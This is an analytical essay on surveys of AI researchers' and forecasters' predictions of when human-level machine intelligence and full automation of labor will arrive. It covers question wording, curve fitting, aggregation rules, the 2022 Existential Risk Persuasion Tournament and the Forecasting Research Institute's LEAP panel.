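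Noticing what needs doing and deciding what to do first are part of an occupation, but they are tasks too. A machine that does both and fits all the pieces together might cost more than separate machines for each piece. That extra cost might justify a gap of a few years, but it is hard to see how it could justify a gap of 69 years.

The two questions also differ in what comes before them. People who get the HLMI question read the definition and an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, then answer. According to Grace and colleagues, people who get the FAOL question first estimate when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate a date for it. Finally, they give a date for all occupations.

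Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team still found the cause unclear after the 2024 round, but thought the different definitions and ways of asking might contribute.

### What could explain the gap

#### Different pictures of a task and a job

People may think of different things when they read "task" and "occupation". AI Impacts' list of tasks includes folding laundry, assembling LEGO and writing a pop song. Someone with examples like these in mind could take "every task" to mean every short, well-defined piece of work. An occupation such as "surgeon" is more likely to bring to mind years of training and responsibility for a patient's life.

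The best evidence for this comes from the 2016 round, in which researchers estimated dates for individual occupations. The table shows how many years away they put a 50% chance, grouped by where they did their undergraduate degree.

| Region | Every task | Surgeon | AI researcher | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 31 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 41 | 124 | 169 |

AI research is made up of tasks, so machines can't do every task before they can do an AI researcher's job. Yet both groups' forecast dates for that job were at least 50 years later than their dates for every task. The Asian group's date for the job was also five years later than its date for every occupation. That order is impossible too, although a difference that small may be noise.

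Asking about an occupation does not always make the forecast decades later. North American researchers expected machines to match surgeons 33 years before they could do every task, which is consistent. The respondents contradicted themselves on their own job, AI research, which they expected machines to match only after they could do every task. People know the awkward parts of their own work and tend to forget that other people's work has them too.

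*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found a similar pattern outside the field. Although 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These beliefs are compatible, because an AI that makes discoveries in chemistry may be of little use to a roofer, but they also fit the idea that people become more cautious when they think about a job they know.

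Some survey answers also suggest that researchers don't take "every task" literally. AI Impacts asked them how likely it is that machines will be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 10%, and for 30 years after HLMI it was 60%. The 10% could be reasonable even if HLMI is taken literally, since a machine could be far ahead at most professions but only just ahead at the hardest one. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in *AI Impacts Survey* when he says the answer makes no sense because a machine built so differently from a person could not beat people at everything and be only slightly better. But both numbers are cautious for a world in which machines already do everything better and more cheaply. They would make more sense if many respondents were imagining machines that are roughly as good as people at most things.

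#### Thinking about the last job

The steps before the FAOL question could also make its date later by bringing obstacles to mind. Someone who has decided that the last job will become automatable in, say, 2150 can't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI question has no step that makes people look for the hardest task.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 20 hard occupations, and each has a 95% chance of being automatable by 2100. If a single advance would settle all of them together, the chance for the whole set is also 95%. If they are independent, the chance is

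0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The truth would be somewhere in between. Someone who thinks about automation in general will probably answer near the top of that range, and someone who has just tried to think of the occupation that is hardest to automate will answer lower. The same reasoning applies to tasks, and there are many more tasks than occupations, so a careful answer about HLMI should be no more optimistic than one about FAOL.

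This explanation can't account for the whole gap. Respondents estimate when AI researchers' work could be automated before they are asked about the last occupation, and in 2016 that estimate was already far too late to be consistent with the date for every task. The first job on the list would also have narrowed the gap. Researchers in 2016 expected truck driving to be automatable in about 11 years, and anyone who started from that figure would have given an earlier date for everything else.

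#### Confusing feasibility with adoption

A respondent might also answer the FAOL question by imagining an economy in which nobody works. Both questions include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, but the phrase "full automation of labor" seems to describe the job market. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues say the question "emphasized consequences for employment". Even specialists make this mistake, as Sarma and colleagues did in their review.

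The dates for single jobs suggest that most respondents followed the instruction. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI could do a truck driver's job by 2027 and a retail salesperson's by 2031. Those dates would have been implausibly early as forecasts of when companies would have replaced every driver and salesperson. Slow adoption also doesn't easily explain the late date for AI researchers, because their employers would be among the first to know about a machine that could do the job and among the most eager to use it.

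The 2023 gap of 69 years also seems too long for adoption alone to explain, since even the slow switch of American factories to electricity paid off within four decades. Some people may still have mistakenly considered adoption when answering the final question, which could have added a decade or two to their answers.

#### An experiment that would separate them

The first two explanations probably account for most of the gap. The word "task" suggests too little, and looking for the last occupation makes people take "all" seriously. These effects can't be separated in AI Impacts' data, because the word "occupation" and the preliminary steps always come together. A survey could separate them by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two would get the question about tasks and two the question about occupations, and one group in each pair would go through the steps first. For tasks, the steps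 would include naming the task they expected to be last. If that group's date for HLMI moved to around 2100, the word "occupation" would have little to do with the gap.

Showing some people both definitions would also be useful, because each person now sees only one and doesn't have to reconcile a date in the 2040s with one near 2100.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

The survey also words its questions about every date in one of two ways, which AI Impacts assigns at random. Some people are given three probabilities and name the year by which the event is that likely to have happened (the fixed-probabilities format). Others are given three lengths of time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate how likely the event is to happen within each (the fixed-years format).

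The fixed-years format gave later dates in every round from 2016 to 2023 for which Grace and colleagues report a comparison. If people had a settled view of how the probability rises over time, their answers to the two formats would agree.

For 2016 the size of the effect comes from a regression on the logarithm of each person's median wait for HLMI, which also allowed for region, gender, citations and seniority. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, and

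e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71

so people who named years expected a wait about 29% shorter than people who named probabilities. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), and its 95% interval runs from about 1% shorter to 49% shorter. In 2023, with many more respondents, the combined forecast was 17 years for people who named years and 34 for people who named probabilities. In calendar terms, that is 2040 and 2057. Even the later of these is a shorter wait than the 37 years that the two formats together gave in 2022, so the big shift toward earlier dates does not depend on the format.

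Adamczewski published the raw answers, which show disagreement across the whole curve. The next table uses the median 2023 answers about HLMI. People given the fixed-probabilities format put the chance at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Their figures for 10 and 40 years are linear interpolations between those points.

| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI, people who named years | Chance of HLMI, people who named probabilities |
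|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

The effect is just as clear for ordinary jobs. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that a retail salesperson's job would be automatable by 2043. Only about 15% of those asked for years gave 2043 or later as the date for a 50% chance.

This may be partly because the two formats give people different starting points. Someone asked about the next ten years may see no sign of the event, write a number close to zero and then raise it cautiously for later dates. For FAOL, the median answers in this format were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone asked to name the year for a 10% chance first looks for the earliest date that seems possible, and may then stay too close to it. Having to name a year for 90% could also suggest that the event is bound to happen, although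 respondents can answer "never".

### Which answers deserve more weight

Psychologists who study forecasting tend to use the fixed-years format. It is also a more direct way to find out whether people think something will happen by a given date, and sceptics can answer zero. Earlier surveys of AI researchers used the fixed-probabilities format, so its answers are easier to compare with theirs. That format also lets people choose dates as far away as they like.

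In the 2023 survey, the fixed-years questions went no later than 2073 for FAOL and 2063 for HLMI, so this half of the sample's apparent views about 2100 come from a curve that analysts extended past the last answer. People in the other format could answer for the end of the century, and their median answers for FAOL were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. Those answers imply a 50% chance by 2093 and roughly 60% by 2100, slightly higher than the even odds in the published curve. In 2016 the median answer for 50% in this format was 100 years, or 2116, so the date moved 23 years earlier between the two surveys.

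In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues average the two formats because earlier research gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate. This is a reasonable default, since the errors partly cancel if one format pushes people too early and the other too late, though not if both are off in the same direction. Researchers dated the survey's narrower tasks in both formats, and many of those dates have now passed, so checking the forecasts against what happened could show which format is more accurate. Until that is settled, it makes sense to rely on the fixed-years answers for the next decade or two, which they cover directly, and on the fixed-probabilities answers for 2100.

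Averaging the answers about tasks with those about occupations is harder to justify. Adamczewski recommends it, and his combined curve for 2023 reaches 50% in 2073. His main reason is that two separate results let people choose the one they like, and he found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. AI Impacts did this itself in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it gave a headline forecast of 37 years and admitted that this "biasedly" leaves out the FAOL answers. Averaging is right if the two questions describe the same event, because both sets of answers then measure the same belief. But if people picture different events, the average is not a forecast for either one.

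The evidence on AI researchers' own jobs suggests that they picture different events when asked about HLMI and FAOL. If so, 2042 is probably too early to reflect what researchers believe about literally every task, and the FAOL date is closer to what they would say if they thought about the hardest ones. But the hardest occupations matter very little to whether AI surpasses people across most domains, so the HLMI answers deserve more weight on that question.

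The FAOL answers, like the HLMI answers, still set a lower bound on the probability for that broader question. Even without the HLMI answers, researchers give at least about even odds this century.

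## How many answers become one curve, and what happens at 2100

Analysts estimate the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2100 by fitting curves to people's answers to AI Impacts' questions and then combining the curves. AI Impacts does not ask anyone for this probability directly. The analysts' choices in fitting and combining the curves often barely change the year when the probability reaches 50%, but they can change the probability for 2100 by 15 percentage points or more.

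### From three answers to a curve

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues represented each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape controls how the yearly chance changes for as long as the event has not happened. With *k* = 1 the chance is the same every year, with a larger *k* it starts low and grows, and with a smaller *k* it is highest at the start.

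A computer then finds the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers. If the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises the sum of the squared gaps:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The group's curve is the average of all N individual curves, year by year:

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Grace and colleagues kept this procedure for the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

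The answers would be hard to combine without fitted curves. Half the respondents name years and the other half name probabilities, and Adamczewski points out that the two kinds of answer can't be averaged together until each person has a full curve. Survey rounds would also be hard to compare without curves, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in one survey and 2043 in another.

The gamma distribution is a questionable choice, though. With two adjustable numbers it can match two answers exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases it matches two and neglects the third, which is always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That multiplies the person's odds by 777. Squared gaps allow this because they treat a miss of a few points near 100% as no worse than the same miss near 50%, although it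 implies a much bigger change in the odds. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

−Σ [ pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ)) ]

which penalises false near-certainty heavily. He judged more than 15% of the original fits to be extremely poor, but changing the loss hardly moved the average curve. He doesn't fully understand why. Most of the fits were acceptable, which is probably a large part of it.

A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that this distorts the far end of the curve, since some respondents may think HLMI will never arrive. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 50, and says the probability will never reach 90%. If "never" is entered as 100 million years, the best-fitting gamma curve goes through the 10% and 50% answers but reaches 90% after about a century.

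### Past the last answer

The latest date in the fixed-years question on HLMI is 40 years out, which was 2063 in the 2023 survey. Of the 1,712 people in Grace and colleagues' comparison of the two formats, 837 answered this question, so their figure for 2100 comes from the fitted curve rather than from an answer.

To see how much the choice of curve matters, take a person who in 2026 gives HLMI a 25% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The year 2100 is 74 years away. Two families of curve, the lognormal and the Weibull, can both match these answers exactly. The lognormal assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Writing Φ for the cumulative bell curve, it gives

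F(t) = Φ( ln(t/40) / 1.03 ), so F(74) = Φ(0.60) ≈ 73%

The Weibull assumes that the yearly chance rises or falls as a power of time, and it gives

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/40)^1.27), so F(74) ≈ 78%

A gamma curve through the same two points gives 77%. Asking the person about a third date, 10 years out, would hardly help to choose between the curves, because the lognormal gives 9% there and the other two give 11%.

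Five points is a modest difference, but all three families assume the probability keeps climbing smoothly. Someone who expects progress to stall after 40 years could give the same two answers and then 55% for 2100. From the two answers alone, we can conclude only that the probability for 2100 is at least 50%.

The raw answers that Adamczewski published make it possible to work out a minimum for the whole group without fitting anything. In the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample, the average probability of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%, and a cumulative probability can't fall later. In the half that named years, at least 50% of people put the 90% point no more than 50 years away, and at least 85% put the 50% point no more than 50 years away. Suppose nobody's probability rises after that, and the remaining 15% of people give HLMI no chance at all. The average for this half is still

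0.50 × 90% + 0.35 × 50% = 62.5%

Together the two halves give at least a 59% chance of HLMI by 2100. The published curve gives between 75% and 80%, so up to about 20 points depend on how analysts extended the curves. The same calculation for full automation of labor (FAOL) gives a minimum of about 28%, compared with 45% to 50% on the published curve. Researchers' odds of HLMI this century are therefore better than even however the curves are extended, but their roughly even odds of FAOL depend on the curve fitting.

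### Rules for combining the curves

The average that AI Impacts uses is one of several possible rules. Imagine three forecasters who each think the chance of HLMI is the same every year, but whose median dates are 10, 30 and 200 years away. Each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with *k* = 1. If *m* is the person's median, then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

For 2100, 74 years out, the three people give probabilities of about 99%, 82% and 23%. The mean is 68% and the median is 82%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 86%. It converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the N odds together, takes the N-th root and converts the result back into a probability.

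| Rule | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 80% after | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 31 years | 160 years | 68% |
| Median of probabilities | 30 years | 70 years | 82% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32 years | 63 years | 86% |

The three rules give median years within two years of each other. Their probabilities for 2100 differ by up to 18 percentage points, and the mean curve reaches 80% probability 90 years later than the median curve.

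#### The mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with a simple case. One expert gives an event a 10% chance, and another gives it 1%. If you think each is equally likely to be the one to trust, your own probability should be half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Taking the mean of a survey works the same way, as if you had picked a respondent at random and adopted that person's beliefs. It also preserves the group's disagreement, because a divided group produces a flat curve.

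The mean's weakness is that it barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If the more sceptical expert said 0.1% instead of 1%, a tenfold drop, the mean would fall only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be much worse. In 2023, the mean answer for how long it would take until HLMI was 90% likely was about 457,000 years. Four answers of "never" among 875 would be enough to produce that mean.

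#### The median

Making the highest or lowest answers more extreme doesn't change the median. In the example above, the third forecaster's median could move from 200 years to 20,000 years and the group's probability for 2100 would still be 82%.

Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because taking the middle probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability. He thinks this is probably a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short for an odd number of continuous, rising curves. The middle probability for a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 50% by then, which means the middle 50% date has arrived. The same argument works for any other percentage. With an even number of people, the two results can differ slightly because there is no single middle person.

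The median is a poor summary when opinion splits into two camps. If 51 people out of 100 give an event a 2% chance and 49 give it 98%, the median is 2%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are split roughly this way.

#### The geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers a lot of weight. It turns 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose two people give 1% and 10%, then both learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. Their probabilities become 9% and 53%, with an arithmetic mean of 31%. But taking the arithmetic mean first, 5.5%, and then applying the evidence gives 37%. The geometric mean of odds comes to 25% in either order. It has also tended to perform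 better in tests on forecasting questions that have since been settled, though those questions mostly looked ahead by months or a few years.

The rule works only if people mean their extreme answers literally. The next table shows how the three forecasters' combined probability for 2100 changes as the most sceptical forecaster becomes more sceptical.

| The sceptic's median date | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
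|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years away | 68% | 82% | 86% |
| 2,000 years away | 61% | 82% | 73% |
| 20,000 years away | 61% | 82% | 56% |
| Never, with no chance at all | 60% | 82% | 0% |

One person who answers zero can therefore overrule everyone else. In the AI Impacts data, many respondents' curves are at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in almost any year, so Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds directly. He tried capping the extremes, for example by counting every probability below 1% as 1%, but the result depended heavily on where he put the cap. When he capped everything at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the ordinary mean. So using the ordinary mean in effect disregards how far anyone goes beyond 10% or 90%. Adamczewski considers this extreme because half of the respondents were asked when the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

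#### A different median

Zhang and colleagues used a fourth rule for their 2019 survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then drew the group's curve using the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters. They had planned to average everyone's probabilities, but switched because earlier research suggested the new rule was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The two medians can come from different people, so the group's curve may not match anyone's view.

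They also applied this rule to the answers from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058 and the 10% date from 2025 to 2032. Their curve for 2016 reaches 80% in 2086 and 90% in 2106, which puts the probability by 2100 at about 87%. The 2023 answers, combined with the mean, give 75% to 80%, although their 50% date is 11 years earlier than on the 2016 curve. At least part of this apparent loss of confidence comes from the rule, because the median of the parameters produces a steeper curve than the mean.

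The median describes what the middle researcher thinks. The mean is arguably the better choice for a reader who wants a probability for 2100 and can't tell which researchers are right, especially for FAOL, where the median depends on which camp is slightly larger.

### The reanalysis of December 2024

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. He made four changes to the original method and said how confident he was that each was an improvement.

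- He showed the range of individual curves around the group's curve (very high confidence).
- He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with equal weight for each (moderate confidence).
- He used the median of the probabilities in place of the mean (very low confidence).
- He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's answers (high confidence).

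The flexible curves made almost no difference to the combined result. They fix the problem of missed answers by passing through every one, but they still need an assumption about what happens after 2063. Adamczewski published the fitted curves and the rest of the code, but has kept the mathematics behind the flexible curves proprietary.

| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
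| Occupations (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years before the forecast for tasks alone, even though half its weight comes from the much later answers about occupations. The switch from mean to median explains this. On every question Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For FAOL, a large majority gives very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, and a few high answers pull the mean above the median. By 2500 most respondents are nearly certain, and a minority of sceptics pulls the mean below the median.

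Using the mean, the published figures give a probability by 2100 of 75% to 80% for tasks and 45% to 50% for occupations, so pooling them with equal weight would give 60% to 65%. Adamczewski's pooled curve gives a little under 80%. The change he is least confident in therefore adds roughly 15 points to the probability for 2100, but the 50% date would be in the 2070s under either rule.

### What a median year leaves out

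Adamczewski recommends summarizing the survey with two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that readers can see how uncertain the forecast is. He advises against giving only the year when the odds reach 50%. Both points still describe only the middle of the group. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, because the pooled forecast combines questions about tasks with questions about occupations, and answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. The low answers for 2103 probably come largely from people who were asked about occupations. But respondents who saw identical questions also disagreed widely. The next table shows the 2023 answers about HLMI before any curve fitting. Seven in ten answers fall between the outer columns.

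| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |

For FAOL, the 50% answers in the same two columns were 20 and 200 years.

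AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. About 44% said "not much", and only 10% said "a lot".

The published charts can also make the researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around each AI Impacts curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might change with a different sample from the same population. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered; the researchers' forecasts had not moved closer together. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

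A median year can't show any of this. If the three invented forecasters had all chosen 30 years, the headline year would have been almost the same, but their average probability for 2100 would have been 82% instead of 68%.

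## Panels that set experts beside superforecasters

AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each survey and pays them the same whatever they answer. A panel keeps the same people, who return for later rounds, write down their reasons and can win prizes for accuracy. The organisers can then see who changed their mind and eventually who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two projects along these lines, a 2022 tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025.

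Both projects included specialists and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The superforecasters' record comes mainly from geopolitical questions that resolved within a couple of years, so it shows skill with probabilities but is little evidence of whether they can forecast AI decades ahead.

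### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Most questions were about catastrophes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill would lead the two groups to agree.

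Participants went through four stages of deliberation in teams, and each team summarized its members' arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The second condition was an experiment to test whether skill at predicting other people's views is an early sign of skill at predicting the distant future, since forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the forecasters.

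The AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2012–2013 poll with Müller, would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

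The two groups disagreed far more about 2050 than about 2100. The experts' probability for 2050 was more than double the superforecasters', but both groups thought AGI likely this century. The samples were tiny, and one or two different answers among the five people could have changed the last row considerably. Bostrom is also an awkward choice of judge for the last date, since he was born in 1973. Participants presumably treated him as a stand-in for a well-informed observer.

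Superforecasters and experts also forecast when one system would pass four tests much like those on Metaculus. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

After the tournament, the institute sent participants another survey, this time without accuracy payments. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. Both figures are much lower than those the same groups had given for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, even though the new deadline was twenty years later. However, many more people answered the later survey, and replacing all human labor is a harder test than convincing Bostrom.

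The forecasts of economic growth show an even bigger gap. The median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year up to 2100, while the median expert gave 19%. So superforecasters thought AGI would probably arrive this century but would almost certainly not bring the growth that some people use to define transformative AI.

#### What the teams argued about

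One team traced its disagreement to the choice of evidence. Some members projected from the models of the previous year or two, while others started from about 75 years of work on AI and the many optimistic predictions that had failed. People who forecast early dates pointed to the rapid improvement in language models and argued that larger versions of existing systems might be enough. People who forecast late dates expected the field to need new scientific ideas, and thought that one system that does everything would be much harder to build than several that each do one thing.

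One of these arguments supported a 55% chance of AGI by 2030 and 100% by 2050. Another supported close to 0% by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and about 70% by 2100.

All these forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They usefully record what careful people thought just before the AI Impacts forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12 years closer, but they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

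#### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, barely changed either group's views on the risks and did not bring the two groups closer together. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

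There are also more mundane explanations. In the comments on the institute's announcement, participants describe slow written exchanges in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, sometimes with more than a week between a forecast and any reply. One commenter gives the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would have made persuasion harder.

About 42% of the experts who took part had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and worry about advanced AI is common in it. The gap between experts and superforecasters on AGI may therefore partly reflect a difference between people inside and outside that movement. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated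 AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### The people on LEAP

LEAP has a much larger and more varied group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

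The institute looked for the kind of expert a government would consult. It listed highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, contributors to the most advanced models and staff of policy institutes. It then expanded the lists to get enough people, and let those it invited recommend others. The expanded lists included about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (about 7%) took part. That is lower than the 10% who responded to the last AI Impacts survey, but LEAP asks participants to complete a survey every month for at least three years.

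The people who accepted differed from those on the original lists, so the institute reweights the experts' answers.

| | Original lists | Respondents | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

The method, called raking, adjusts for one trait at a time. If lab employees are too rare among the respondents, each of their answers counts for more. Correcting one trait can upset another, so a computer repeats the cycle until every trait is close to its target. Murphy and colleagues also give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight.

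Reweighting hardly changed the results of the first three surveys, which is good evidence that the extra effective altruists are not driving LEAP's forecasts. But reweighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the lab employees who agreed to fill in a monthly survey are more cautious about AI than colleagues who were too busy, giving them double weight increases the effect of their caution on the results.

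### What panelists do each month

A monthly survey has five or six questions. Panelists see background information, past data and the rules for deciding the outcome, then give their forecasts and explain them. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that, so the superforecasters earn about a quarter as much per hour.

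Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no questions the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lower score is better. Suppose someone believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability *r*. The score they should expect is

0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × r²

A panelist who believes an event is 80% likely gets an expected score of 0.16 by reporting 80%, 0.20 by reporting 100% and 0.25 by reporting 50%. Lower scores are better, so panelists do best by reporting what they believe. The rules for other kinds of question also reward honesty. When panelists name the year by which they think something is 25% likely, for example, the penalty for a year that turns out too late is three times the penalty for one that is too early by the same amount.

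These rewards work much less well for AGI, because someone who gives it an 80% chance before 2100 will probably never collect a prize for being right. LEAP therefore mixes short-range and long-range questions, so that analysts can later check whether the people who did well on the short-range questions gave different long-range forecasts than the other participants.

#### Where the disagreement lies

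Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people. They combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, the first part made up 49% of the total and the second 51%. The experts' individual uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement among them, so a good deal of uncertainty would remain even if they all came to agree.

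Profession explained very little of this. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts on the same questions, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Economists often sound more sceptical about AI than computer scientists, but the LEAP results suggest that much of the contrast arises because the two groups usually answer different questions. The evidence is weaker for staff at frontier AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

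The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% after the first one and by another 4% after the second. Later changes in the published averages could therefore come from people dropping out, unless the analysis includes only those who answered both surveys being compared.

### When the panel is its own judge

Some questions about AI have no official statistic that could settle them, so the institute asks the panel itself when the time comes. In an early LEAP question, it described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each level as the best match for reality.

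In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can draft a publishable novel and drive a car anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, it can surpass the best human minds and workers, repair plumbing and run a film studio. The rapid scenario is very close to AI surpassing human capability across most domains, but by 2030. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

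The institute at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In November 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%.

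The objection is right, and a little algebra shows how much it matters. If a panelist answers with the share they expect on average, then

expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + (1 − P(rapid)) × share if not

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. Their answer should be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to agree about what has happened would give the same answer.

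The post slightly overstates the problem. It compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, and suggests that someone who thinks an eruption 49% likely should answer 0%. That would be the best answer if the aim were to name the most likely percentage. But the institute scores percentage estimates by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, here 49%. It is unclear how many panelists worked this out.

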